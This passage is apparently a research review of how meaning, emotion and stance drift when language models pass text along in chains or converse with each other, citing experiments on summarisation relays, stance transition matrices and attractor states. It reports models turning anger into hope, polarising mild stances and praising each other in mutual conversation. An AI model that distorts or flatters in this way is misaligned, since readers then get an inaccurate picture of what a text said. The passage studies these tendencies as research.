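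Other explanations are possible. The betrayal explains why the writer has to move, so a model asked for the important parts has a reason to keep it. The disgusted post mostly insults a company the writer has already left. Rude language also vanished from Perez and colleagues' chains, and a post that calls people vile is mostly rude language. With only one post per emotion, no one can tell whether the model filters out disgust or just this way of expressing it. A calm statement of disgust, such as "what they did to those animals turned my stomach", might be better preserved.

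A text can also keep its emotional label after it has stopped expressing the emotion. One chain began with an overjoyed and frightened post, partly in capitals ("I'M SHAKING"), and ended with a message that described "the user" as feeling "a mix of high excitement and significant anxiety". If the angry posts changed in the same way, many of the 94% may report that a user is angry rather than express anger.

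That example comes from a separate set of five posts that gave the same news with increasing intensity. On a seven-point intensity scale, the strongest post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 and the second strongest from 5.05 to 1.50, below a post that had started with only mild feeling. When Ghafouri and Ferrara combined five such posts in one text, the gap between the calmest and most intense parts shrank from 4.54 points to 1.29. The judge was inconsistent, so small differences mean little. In an earlier check, it gave the second strongest original an average of 4.1, almost a point below 5.05. But the drops of three points or more are too large for this inconsistency to explain.

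A text's emotional wording can affect how a model judges the events it describes. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added an emotion to descriptions of moral situations and asked seven models how acceptable the behaviour was. Positive emotions raised the rating by up to 1.21 points out of 7, and negative ones lowered it by up to 1.15. Up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements reversed. Smaller models shifted more than larger ones. So a model that receives an account of corruption with the disgust removed and hope added may judge the corruption more leniently, although no one has tested this at the end of a chain.

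### The last rewrite

The share of texts classified as anger fell by 6 percentage points over 100 rounds, then by 35 points in the single rewrite for a human reader. The share classified as anxiety fell by 4 points and then by 69. Most of the texts that left these two categories were then classified as hope. Joy was unaffected.

Ghafouri and Ferrara think that the words "human reader" prompt the model to act on its training to be helpful, and that the model equates being helpful with being positive. This is plausible, but they report no run in which the model rewrote the original angry post for a human reader without a chain first. Without that comparison, it's impossible to tell whether the hundred rounds contributed anything. They may have reduced the angry post to a brief report that was easy to make positive, or a single rewrite of the original might have produced the same result.

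The result at round 100 suggested that anger survives, but changing a few words in the instruction had a larger effect than all the repetition. This is a problem for anyone who uses chains to forecast what happens to moral content.

### What readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people online for each of five reading experiments. Some participants read original texts, and others read versions that had gone through 100 rounds and the final rewrite. The ratings in the table are on scales from 1 to 7.

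| Text | Question | Original | After the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library article | Enough information? | 3.49 | 2.86 |
| Sweeteners, cautious | Credible author? | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Sweeteners, assertive | Credible author? | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Personal data | Several perspectives, presented fairly? | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Personal data | Do I understand the issue well? | 4.71 | 3.39 |
| Campus speaker | Both sides presented fairly? | 6.46 | 4.46 |
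| Calm post about a new job | Genuine feelings? | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| Excited post about a new job | Genuine feelings? | 6.02 | 4.74 |

According to the paper's summary, content from a chain seems more credible but conveys less. The evidence supports the second claim. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. This difference reflects what the text contained more than how well people remembered it. Almost no one in the second group could name the number of new jobs, because the final version didn't mention it. Those who chose the answer "This information was not provided" were right about the text but received no credit.

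The finding about credibility rests only on the sweetener texts, whose originals were exaggerated. The cautious one called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar" with a "merely hypothetical" link to weight, and the other called their benefits an "irrefutable fact". Almost any normal sentence would seem more credible than either. The final version of the cautious text also seemed more convincing than the original (4.32 against 3.28), and it had gained a new claim about people eating more later in the day. Researchers would have to start from ordinary writing to show that chains make it more credible.

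Perceived fairness fell most for the text on whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The original gave four arguments, two on each side. The version after the chain lists them as a "four-pillar framework" and adds that the university must balance them. It takes neither side, but readers rated it two points lower for presenting both sides fairly, probably because it gives no arguments for either. Their average support for hosting the speaker hardly changed (4.84 and 4.71), but they were less confident in their position. They also rated physical safety as more important, at 4.43 out of 5 against 4.00.

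Only one question in these experiments came close to asking for a moral judgement. Readers of the personal data text rated how much they agreed that organisations that fail to balance access and privacy are acting irresponsibly. Agreement fell from 5.92 to 5.42. The change is small and comes from one of seven questions about one text, but its direction is what one would expect if readers respond less strongly to a list of trade-offs than to people's reasons.

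The emotional experiments used only the posts that varied in intensity. Readers of the final versions felt less connected to the writer and understood the writer's feelings less well, which is unsurprising because the writer had become "the user". Nobody tested how people react when a chain removes disgust at wrongdoing, or when the last rewrite turns anger into hope.

Readers in each experiment appear to have seen only one of the 100 final versions of each text. The final versions of the text about personal data fell into two very different groups, so showing readers a different one could have changed the result.

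### Would another instruction give another result?

All of Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains used one model and one instruction to pass on the important parts, which is a request to summarise. A hundred summaries in a row will remove quotations, doubts and outbursts, so it is hard to separate the model's own tendencies from the effect of the prompt.

Earlier chains show that the prompt's wording matters. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) describes a rumour chain of 15 agents whose prompt asked them to paraphrase the message. They tended to lengthen it, whereas people in such chains shorten it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports a rerun of a 15-agent telephone game whose original prompt told agents to pass on the information "as accurately as possible". One version of the rerun left out that phrase, and another asked agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The researchers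 concluded that the high accuracy reported in earlier work came from the instruction and was not a general property of model chains.

Studies of a single rewrite have found different effects on emotion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that edited essays about self-driving cars added emotional language, especially words for positive feeling and trust, while human editors barely changed the emotional balance. In one example, the model removed the drawbacks of self-driving cars. In *CLEAR* (2025), a Llama model's rewrites generally made arguments more neutral in tone and left them with far fewer premises. A chain that repeated the first kind of rewriting might drift toward enthusiasm, and one that repeated the second might drift toward flatness. Both would tend to lose the reasons that show how an argument frames a moral issue.

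Positive feeling also seems to build up in conversations between models. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compares simulated chats with human ones and finds the simulated ones more positive, with less variety of emotion. The researchers suggest that agents reinforce each other's optimism. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, came closest to the human pattern. The positivity of the simulated chats makes it less likely that the hope in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains is specific to Gemini, though agents in a chat, unlike those in a relay, add their own opinions.

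The first step may also matter more for values than repetition does. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), agents with value profiles based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, discussed questions with each other. Many failed to express their assigned values at the start, and there was comparatively little drift afterward. Here too, a language model judged which values an agent had expressed, and its judgments agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

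Better instructions can protect moral framing in a single round of summarising. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) tests prompts that ask a model to find the morally loaded words in a news article and keep them in the summary. Human readers judged that these summaries preserved the moral framing better, with no loss of overall quality. Experts who reviewed the summaries stressed keeping quotations, which had half-lives of one to three rounds in the library chains. No one has tested the prompt over many rounds, where a second model would have to recognise the same words as moral after the first had shortened the text around them.

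### Stories and their morals

An early simulation by Perez and colleagues, in which 50 agents in a row retold a story, is the closest example of a story-retelling chain. The text stayed the same for long periods between sudden revisions, and its meaning remained similar from about the 14th to the 41st agent. The word "magic" lasted almost throughout, while "learn" disappeared within a few generations. Perez and colleagues tracked words and similarity between versions but did not score the story's moral.

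A moral can change while the plot stays the same. In Aesop's fable, a hardworking ant refuses to share its food with a grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) compares the morals that models and people draw from the same stories. Wu and Piper translated plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, into the countries' main languages. Three people wrote down the moral of each story in each language, which gave 588 human morals. Seven models did the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

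Morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash resembled an individual person's moral more closely than two people's morals in the same language resembled each other. Wu and Piper interpret this to mean that the models' morals are near the centre of the human answers. But the models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

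Wu and Piper had two models label the morals with Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. Model-written morals contained more of the values that were already common in the human ones, such as security and benevolence, and fewer of the rare ones, such as power and hedonism. Human morals were also much more likely to express none of the ten. One person wrote "Fate takes strange paths", for example, which is hard to assign to any value. GPT-4o assigned no value to 36% of human morals and under 3% of the models', while Gemini assigned none to 4.8% and 0.1%. Both labellers found a gap in the same direction, but its size differed greatly between them.

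In a separate survey with over 2,100 comparisons, readers in all 14 languages nevertheless consistently preferred GPT-4o's moral for a story to one written by a person, even a person from their own country. If editors chose between versions of a story in the same way, their choices would do little to correct a drift toward common values.

Wu and Piper discarded about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's, which could exaggerate the difference between people and models. The similarity results kept the same direction when they put these morals back. A larger limitation for studying chains is that each model read the story only once. If each retelling in a chain were organised around the moral the model found in the previous one, lessons about power or pleasure would probably become rarer each round. A chain that only retold the plot might keep the events that support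 several lessons and never settle on one.

There is some evidence that moral signals survive a rewrite. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Secret Keepers* (2024) compared people's scores on these five with the words they used, before and after Gemini, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 rewrote their texts. Most of the expected links survived, such as the one between loyalty and words about family, though Llama 2 preserved fewer than the other models. These links are evidence about the author, and a text can keep them while its argument changes. One rewrite is also a weak test. If disgust had disappeared at a constant rate over the first ten rounds of Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, a single rewrite would have removed it only about 17% of the time.

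## Does a chain change which side a text takes?

A text can lose its quotations, its expressions of disgust and the names of the people who objected, and still support the same side. Among the models tested, the stronger ones seldom switch a text's side in a single pass. They often change how firmly the text supports that side, but some experiments find that the support becomes firmer and others that it becomes weaker.

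### Four arguments in one text

Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote two texts about policy disputes, each with two arguments for a proposal and two against. They classed one argument on each side as strong and the other as weak. The distinction comes from the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, who call an argument strong if it comes readily to people's minds and seems relevant and persuasive to them.

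| Dispute | Side | Strong argument | Weak argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes | For | More housing makes it affordable for working families | Denser building cuts car emissions |
| | Against | Traffic, parking and the look of the area get worse | Residents should have a say in zoning |
| Hosting a controversial speaker at a university | For | A university should protect free speech | Students learn from views that challenge them |
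| | Against | The event could turn violent | The university's reputation could suffer |

For each argument, they listed eight key ideas, such as "working families" for the first one, and counted how many the text still contained after 100 rounds of their usual relay instruction. Strong arguments kept two of their eight ideas (0.25) and weak ones about one (0.14). This gap was larger for the speaker (0.133) than for housing (0.075). Arguments for and against the proposals kept about the same share of their ideas, 0.19 and 0.20.

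Ghafouri and Ferrara then ran each of the eight arguments through 100 chains on its own, with only a short introduction to the dispute. Without competition, strength made little difference. The strong housing arguments had an advantage of 0.04, and the weak arguments about the speaker did slightly better than the strong ones. Four of the arguments show how much the presence of others matters:

| Argument | Alone | Alongside the other three |
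|---|---|---|
| Car emissions (weak) | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| University's reputation (weak) | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Free speech (strong) | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Violence (strong) | 0.28 | 0.29 |

On average, weak arguments lost 15 percentage points when they appeared alongside other arguments, and strong ones lost 3. Ghafouri and Ferrara call this competitive filtering and compare it to Chong and Druckman's finding that strong arguments beat weak ones mainly when people hear both.

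The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A comparison of the two losses across the eight arguments gave a p-value of 0.13, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time. The study's other tests give far smaller p-values because they count chains rather than arguments. Two hundred chains can show precisely what happens to these eight arguments, but they are weak evidence about strong arguments in general, because the study has only four.

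The free speech argument is also odd because it gained from competition. If arguments were only competing for space, it should have lost some. This may be because a model summarising a dispute uses the usual labels for its two sides, which for a row about a campus speaker are "free speech" and "safety". A strong argument would then survive because it is the conventional name for a side.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also write that weak arguments "disappear", but 0.14 of eight ideas is still about one idea. In the "four-pillar" campus text, the weak arguments were reduced to labels but still present.

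### A filter for quality or for familiarity?

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that their chains filter arguments by quality, not ideology. The results for the two texts support the claim about ideology well. Pooled figures could obscure an ideological lean if the model favoured apartment buildings but opposed the speaker, so the separate results matter more. The gap between the two sides was 0.003 for housing and 0.009 for the speaker. Each side had 16 key ideas, so the larger gap amounts to about a seventh of one idea.

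But this result comes from one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, on two issues, with one text for each. A model could treat both sides of a zoning dispute evenly and still favour one side on abortion or immigration. The result rules out a large lean on these two texts, but it doesn't show how large any lean would be with other texts, issues or models.

"Quality" is the more doubtful half. Ghafouri and Ferrara based their measure of argument strength partly on earlier surveys of which arguments people think of, then checked it with ratings from a language model. Strength in this sense is closer to familiarity and persuasiveness than to soundness. The argument that residents should have a say in zoning may be sound, but parking comes to mind more quickly. A filter like this would make familiar arguments more dominant whether or not they were better. This matters for moral content, where an unusual consideration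 is sometimes the important one.

The study also can't show whether a text changes sides. Both texts began balanced, so neither had a side to switch from. The chains that carried a single argument began on one side, but Ghafouri and Ferrara counted only which ideas remained. A text can keep "housing costs" and "working families" while changing from an argument for new apartments to a neutral note that some people mention housing costs.

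### From a stance to an argument and back

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested stance directly, with two calls to the same model:

1. The model gets a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. It writes an argument of at most 100 words that fits the stance, without naming it.
2. A fresh call gets only the proposition and the argument, and picks the stance that the argument takes from the same five.

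This is a single round of iterated learning, in which the stance is the hypothesis and the argument is the data. Liu and colleagues used 112 propositions from a collection of debate topics and repeated the two steps 100 times for each proposition and starting stance.

They put the results in a transition matrix, a table with five rows and five columns. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that the second call reads an argument written for stance i as stance j. Each row adds up to 1. If the model preserved every stance perfectly, the matrix would have 1s along the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. The stance preservation rate is the average of the five diagonal entries, averaged again over all the propositions:

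stance preservation rate = (T₀₀ + T₁₁ + T₂₂ + T₃₃ + T₄₄) / 5

Random picking would score 0.2. This is how arguments written by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, fared on average:

| Starting stance | Read as the same | Read as firmer, same side | Read as milder, same side | Read as the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | – | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 77.7% | – | 7.6% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 86.3% | – | 0.1% |
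| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | – | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Neutral arguments stayed neutral 70.3% of the time, and the rest were counted as taking a side. The five preserved shares average 59.3%. GPT-5.4 classifies nearly every text that takes a side as taking it strongly.

Liu and colleagues sort the errors into five patterns, of which three account for most of the drift. Polarisation turns "agree" into "agree strongly", or "disagree" into "disagree strongly". Flipping moves a text to the other side. Deviation from neutrality gives a neutral text a side. The table gives each as a share of all texts, with the five starting stances equally common:

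| Model | Stance preservation rate | Polarisation | Flipping | Deviation from neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.244 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.683 | 0.191 | 0.069 | 0.030 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.673 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.593 | 0.328 | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.570 | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3 | 0.545 | 0.216 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.519 | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.016 |
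| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.438 | 0.158 | 0.180 | 0.137 |

The remaining errors make a stance milder. If models simply had trouble telling "agree" from "agree strongly", they should make both kinds of error about equally often. Polarisation was more common than moderation in all nine models, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the errors tend towards stronger stances.

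The preservation rate counts every error equally, so it doesn't show how often a text changes sides. GPT-5.4 has a lower preservation rate than Llama 4 Maverick, but it is much better at keeping a text on its side. Among the arguments that started with a side, about 99% kept it with GPT-4.1, 98% with GPT-5.4, 90% with Llama 4 Maverick and 77% with GPT-3.5. The lowest share was about 68%, with the small model Gemma 3n E4B.

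Several models flip mild agreement more often than any other stance. Llama 3.3 70B never flipped "agree strongly", but it flipped "agree" 29% of the time. GPT-4o-mini flipped "agree strongly" 7% of the time and "agree" 26% of the time. Liu and colleagues noticed that models sometimes mistake a cautious supporting argument that concedes points to the other side for an opposing one.

### Attempts to reduce the drift

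Liu and colleagues tried four remedies on GPT-4o-mini. They had it read each argument five times with the options shuffled, gave it worked examples, asked it to choose a stance in words before giving a letter, and asked it to check its answer. None moved the preservation rate far from 0.57. Making it always give its most probable answer didn't help either (0.571). Its reading was already close to deterministic, like that of a learner who always picks the most likely hypothesis. So if its chains ended at the extremes, this wouldn't show that it assigns a high prior probability to people holding extreme views.

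Reversing the order of the options barely changed the overall preservation rate, but it changed which side was preserved more often. When "agree strongly" came first, GPT-4o-mini preserved that answer 93% of the time and "disagree strongly" 78%. When the order was reversed, it preserved "agree strongly" 83% of the time and "disagree strongly" 91%. A lean toward one side in such a matrix may therefore come partly from the order of the options.

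GPT-5.4 did improve when asked to check its work:

| GPT-5.4's instructions | Stance preservation rate | "Agree" preserved | "Agree" flipped | "Neutral" preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.593 | 15% | 8% | 70% |
| Check the answer | 0.613 | 24% | 19% | 70% |
| Check it as an impartial third party | 0.637 | 30% | 25% | 72% |
| The same, with medium reasoning effort | 0.775 | 72% | 1% | 61% |

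Checking alone preserved "agree" more often, but it also flipped "agree" three times as often. Raising the reasoning effort, which is how much the model works through before answering, removed most of the flipping, but neutral texts then took a side more often. The best setting therefore depends on whether a user wants more to protect mild views or neutral ones.

### Is the writer or the reader at fault?

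To find out where the drift arises, Liu and colleagues asked nine people to label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each starting stance. They treated the majority label as correct.

The 20 arguments GPT-5.4 wrote for "agree" were on the opposite side from the start. One opens by saying that AI should not be abandoned but needs a careful approach, which is a mild argument against the proposition. People and model alike read all 20 "agree strongly" arguments as intended, so GPT-5.4 wasn't refusing to criticise AI. The difficulty may be the proposition itself, since it's hard to be mildly in favour of abandoning something altogether. A model that tries to be mild can end up arguing for regulation instead.

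For "disagree", the error arose when GPT-5.4 read the arguments. People labelled all 20 "disagree", but GPT-5.4 labelled them all "disagree strongly". One argument praised AI's benefits and recommended strict rules on its dangerous uses. A person reading it would get the intended stance, and would see the polarisation only if they asked the model to summarise the author's position.

Individual annotators matched the majority label 74% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched it 47% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, since each one's own vote counts toward the majority. Because even they often disagreed with the majority, a perfect preservation rate is probably out of reach for human readers too. The check uses only one proposition, which is also the paper's example of flipping.

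### If the passes were repeated

Liu and colleagues measured one pass and left longer chains to future work, so the effect of repeated passes has to be extrapolated. The extrapolation here assumes that the stance GPT-5.4 reads goes to a new writer, whose argument goes to a new reader, and so on, with the same average rates in every pass.

In each pass, 14.7% of the texts at "agree" stay there, so after two passes only about 2% remain (0.147²), while about 89% are at "agree strongly" and 9% are on the other side. Nearly all texts at "disagree" end up at "disagree strongly". Neutral texts move more slowly, and 17% are still neutral after five passes (0.703⁵) and 3% after ten. GPT-5.4 almost never reads an argument as neutral if it takes a side, so almost no texts return to the middle. Almost every chain would reach one of the two extremes within ten passes.

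After that, the averages imply a very slow drift between the extremes. GPT-5.4 moves 1.1% of "disagree strongly" texts to the other side per pass, but only 0.2% of "agree strongly" texts. Over several hundred passes, the chain would approach a stationary distribution with somewhat more than 80% of texts at "agree strongly", whatever stance they started from.

This last prediction is almost certainly wrong, because the matrix averages over 112 propositions and a real chain is about only one. The 1.1% has a standard error of 0.9 points, about what one would expect if GPT-5.4 flipped nearly every "disagree strongly" argument on one proposition and almost none on the other 111. In that case, a chain on that one proposition would flip at once and the rest would stay where they were, rather than all drifting slowly toward agreement.

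Averaging over propositions also makes stances look more fragile than they are. GPT-5.4 preserved neutrality more than 95% of the time on 42 of the 112 propositions. After five passes, at least 77% of the texts on those 42 would still be neutral (0.95⁵). That is at least 29% of all texts, while the averaged matrix gives 17%. After 20 passes, at least 13% of all texts would still be neutral, while the averaged matrix gives fewer than 0.1%.

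The 2% for "agree" is too low for the same reason. The spread between propositions implies that about 7% or 8% would still be at "agree" after two passes. Texts on the least stable propositions leave "agree" first, so the ones that remain are mostly about propositions on which the model preserves the stance well. Liu and colleagues have published the matrix for each proposition, so anyone can calculate the endpoint for each one and then average them.

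### Why one experiment sharpens and another softens

Liu and colleagues found that mild stances became extreme, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara found that texts about sweeteners converged on moderate certainty, with the most assertive ones becoming milder. Both results can be right, because the chains in the two experiments pass on different things.

In a chain built from Liu and colleagues' two steps, only the stance would pass from one round to the next. Each writer would start from a word such as "agree" and write a new argument to fit it, without seeing any doubts in the previous one. A short argument written for an assigned side naturally gives the reasons for that side, so it gives a reader little sign that the author was only mildly convinced. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains pass on the text itself, and a model that summarises an emphatic text tends to drop the emphasis.

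Ghafouri and Ferrara rated how assertive a text sounds, while Liu and colleagues asked which side it takes and how strongly. These measures can differ for the same text. An invented example is "Closing the town centre to cars would reduce injuries, improve the air and make shopping more pleasant." Its tone is calm, so a judge might put it near the middle of a scale of assertiveness. But it gives three reasons for one side and none for the other, so a model might well label it "agree strongly". A chain could therefore make a text sound less assertive while strengthening the stance it takes.

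The two experiments also used different topics and models. The question about sweeteners is factual, while the debate propositions are mostly about policy. Liu and colleagues tested nine models, but not the Gemini model used in the other experiment. No one has yet run the same texts through both procedures.

Liu and colleagues' set-up matches the case where someone asks a model to draft a message opposing a plan and the recipient asks a model what the message means. Ghafouri and Ferrara's is closer to a news report that passes through several summaries. Real chains may mix the two, and whenever one model reduces a text to a position and another writes it up again, that polarising step could undo the effect of the summaries.

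### When models talk to each other

In a conversation, each model sees everything said so far and adds its own views, so more pulls the text away from its starting point than in a relay. In 2025, Anthropic described an extreme case in its system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's tests of the model. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom".

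In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the two copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively and moved on to spiritual or poetic language, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Some included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had emerged without intentional training.

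Even in automated audits that gave Claude a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. One began with a plan for a criminal network and ended in short lines of Buddhist-sounding verse. Its content changed much more than in any of the stance experiments, although it ended in a mood and a subject more than on a side in a dispute.

When Anthropic let the models end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase. An experiment with a fixed number of turns can therefore reach an endpoint that conversations would rarely reach if participants could leave. The same caution applies to a 100-round relay, in which every agent has to pass something on.

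Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, offer a possible explanation from earlier commentary, that each copy returns its partner's positive tendencies slightly amplified and the effect compounds. They also looked for attractors in other models by having pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics, such as free college and the death penalty, for 20 turns. In most conversations, one model had instructions to support a viewpoint and the other to oppose it.

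Ko and Geiping represented the content and style of each reply as 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for its topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations ended in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. These regions were broad, but the distance from each to its nearest neighbour was greater than its own spread. They stayed distinct when the models had no assigned sides.

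When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. Along the line from a model's usual endpoint to its partner's, Claude 4.5 Haiku moved 27% of the way on average and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Both also moved away from that line by about three quarters of its length, so they were not simply compromising. Partners of Claude Haiku made more remarks about the conversation itself, and partners of GPT-4o-mini gave more praise.

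These shared habits of speech did not always lead to agreement. After every turn, each model rated its own agreement with six statements on the topic from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models generally moved toward neutrality, whether they had started as supporters or opponents. Some GPT opponents became more supportive during the debate. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive, and although its replies came to resemble its partners', their stances still differed.

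When assigned no side, each model settled at its own level of support, with Grok above the midpoint and Claude Haiku below it. The models' positions did not become steadily more extreme, as repeated passes through Liu and colleagues' matrix would suggest. However, these levels are averages over topics as unrelated as zoos, the corporate tax rate and Pokémon GO, so a model that scores above the midpoint may have no political leaning and may simply tend to favour whatever is proposed.

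## Do chains of models drift the way chains of people do?

In the first direct comparison, an early version of ChatGPT kept the same kinds of story details that people keep, such as threats and bad news. The match is less clear for tone. People often pass on disgusting stories, but one 2026 model chain lost an expression of disgust within ten rounds. How to interpret these results depends partly on why human traditions stay stable, which researchers of cultural evolution still dispute.

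### Stability without faithful copying

People rarely repeat a story or a recipe exactly, yet traditions can stay recognisable for centuries. Dan Sperber, a French anthropologist and cognitive scientist, proposed cultural attraction theory to explain this. It holds that people rebuild what they receive in similar ways because their minds and circumstances are alike.

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word and a student who writes it correctly in her notes. If she had copied the mistake, it would have passed to anyone who borrowed the notes. Most human transmission mixes copying with this kind of reconstruction. A child learning to tie her shoes does best to imitate closely, while an experienced cook adapts a new recipe to his taste from the start.

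Reconstruction makes culture stable only if people's changes tend in the same direction. Children hear "red" applied to many shades, but they settle on nearly the same central red because human colour vision makes that shade stand out. No shade of crimson or indigo stands out in this way, so people's ideas of those colours vary more.

Claidière and colleagues also use an invented community that has borrowed the Latin word "data". Some people say "dahta" and others "dayta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. Each "dahta" also leads to four uses of "dayta", because listeners adapt it to English sounds, but each "dayta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dahta". If s is the current share of "dahta", every use in this round leads on average to the following uses in the next:

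- "dahta": 5s + 0.1(1 − s)
- "dayta": 4s + 5(1 − s)

The shares stop changing when the ratio of "dayta" to "dahta" is the square root of 4/0.1, or about 6.3, which is 86% "dayta" and 14% "dahta". This happens even if almost everyone said "dahta" at the start. Neither pronunciation reproduces itself better, so the whole shift comes from listeners turning one into the other.

### Copying and choosing

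Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich developed the main rival approach, which treats culture more like biological evolution. On this view, people copy fairly faithfully, and culture changes because they are selective about what and whom they copy. Parents, for example, usually choose a baby's name from those already in use. People may prefer a variant for its content, because most people use it, or because someone they admire does. Copying errors matter little if people average over several examples or all copy the same admired person.

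Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, distinguishes the two approaches by what happens to the content. In one, a person with a preference for some content takes in a story as it is and then remembers or forgets it. In the other, Sperber's, she changes the story while taking it in. Buskell thinks most researchers now accept that both processes occur, so the dispute is mostly about how much each contributes. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, defends attraction theory on this point, arguing that transmission relies less on imitation and teaching than on abilities such as argument and selective trust, which may not serve to reproduce ideas faithfully.

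Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of attraction, in which each variant almost always leads to the same variant again. As Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) point out in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, attraction then covers every kind of cultural change. No experiment could count against a theory that broad, but experiments can test the narrower claim that people's reconstructions shape culture more than their choices about what to copy.

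### What each view predicts for a chain

In a single-file chain, each text has exactly one successor, so no text can have more descendants than another. Each participant has only one person to learn from, so prestige and conformity have no effect. Participants can choose only which parts of a text to keep. Chains are therefore better for detecting reconstruction than for measuring the choices that Boyd, Richerson and Henrich emphasise, and they can make those choices look less important than they are in a population.

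The table gives what one would expect from three simple kinds of participant.

| | Copies with random errors | Copies, but keeps only favoured parts | Rebuilds from shared expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains with different starting texts | Stay different | Lose the same kinds of detail | Converge |
| New details | Differ from chain to chain | Rare | Similar in many chains |
| A mistake planted halfway | Stays | Stays, unless it is in a part people drop | Disappears |

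Strachan, Curioni and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission* that copying and reconstruction often predict the same results in ordinary transmission chains. If a story mentions that a wife cooked dinner and the fifth retelling still mentions it, everyone may have remembered it, or the third person may have forgotten it and the fourth filled the gap with what she expected. Counting the details that survive can't distinguish these explanations. It would help to start some chains from a version without the cooking and check whether it appears.

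### Attractors and priors

An attractor is a pattern in the results, and a prior is one possible cause of it. Sperber, whom Buskell quotes, compares an attractor to a mutation rate and says that it "does not physically 'attract' anything". Buskell sorts the causes, which attraction theorists call factors of attraction, into three kinds:

- **Reconstructive learning.** People interpret what they receive in the light of their knowledge, feelings and habits of thought.
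- **Motives.** The Qing dynasty made the Manchu haircut compulsory on pain of death, so it spread whether or not people found it natural.
- **Environment.** People without clay can't take up pottery.

A prior belongs to the first kind. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the prior alone determines where a chain settles, but only under certain conditions. In Cui and Yu's coin chains, GPT-4o drifted to "all heads", an attractor that did not match its prior. The instruction in a model chain also acts rather like the Qing edict, as Ghafouri and Ferrara showed with their last rewrite for a human reader.

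Buskell finds that researchers use "attractor" in four senses: a tendency for people to change things in a patterned way, a point where variants cluster, a variant that becomes more common, and an equilibrium where the population settles. He uses Claidière and Sperber's 2007 model of smoking to show that these don't always coincide. In the model, each new smoker picks an older one to learn from and ends up smoking between 0 and 30 cigarettes a day. Learners tend to shift what they see toward 5 or 25. If they choose whom to learn from at random, the population clusters around those two numbers. If they strongly prefer to learn from people who smoke ten a day, it clusters around ten, although the learners' tendency to shift is the same. A single-file chain would reveal only the tendency to shift toward 5 and 25.

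Perez and colleagues' measure of position in their telephone-game chains belongs to the fourth meaning, since it extrapolates to where a line would settle.

### Chains of people

In 2007, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky tested the theorem directly in people. Each participant learned from examples how one quantity depended on another, then predicted the second quantity for new values of the first. Those predictions became the next participant's examples. Chains began with a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs, and most ended at a rising straight line within nine participants. Convergence from such different starts is better evidence for a shared expectation than the loss of the starting pattern alone. GPT-3 also favoured rising relationships in the earlier work on function learning.

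Human chains can also strengthen weak biases. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two experiments in which participants passed on a small artificial language with unpredictable variation, such as two plural endings used at random. The variation gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it. Kirby and colleagues' simulations predict this result for learners who choose the most probable hypothesis.

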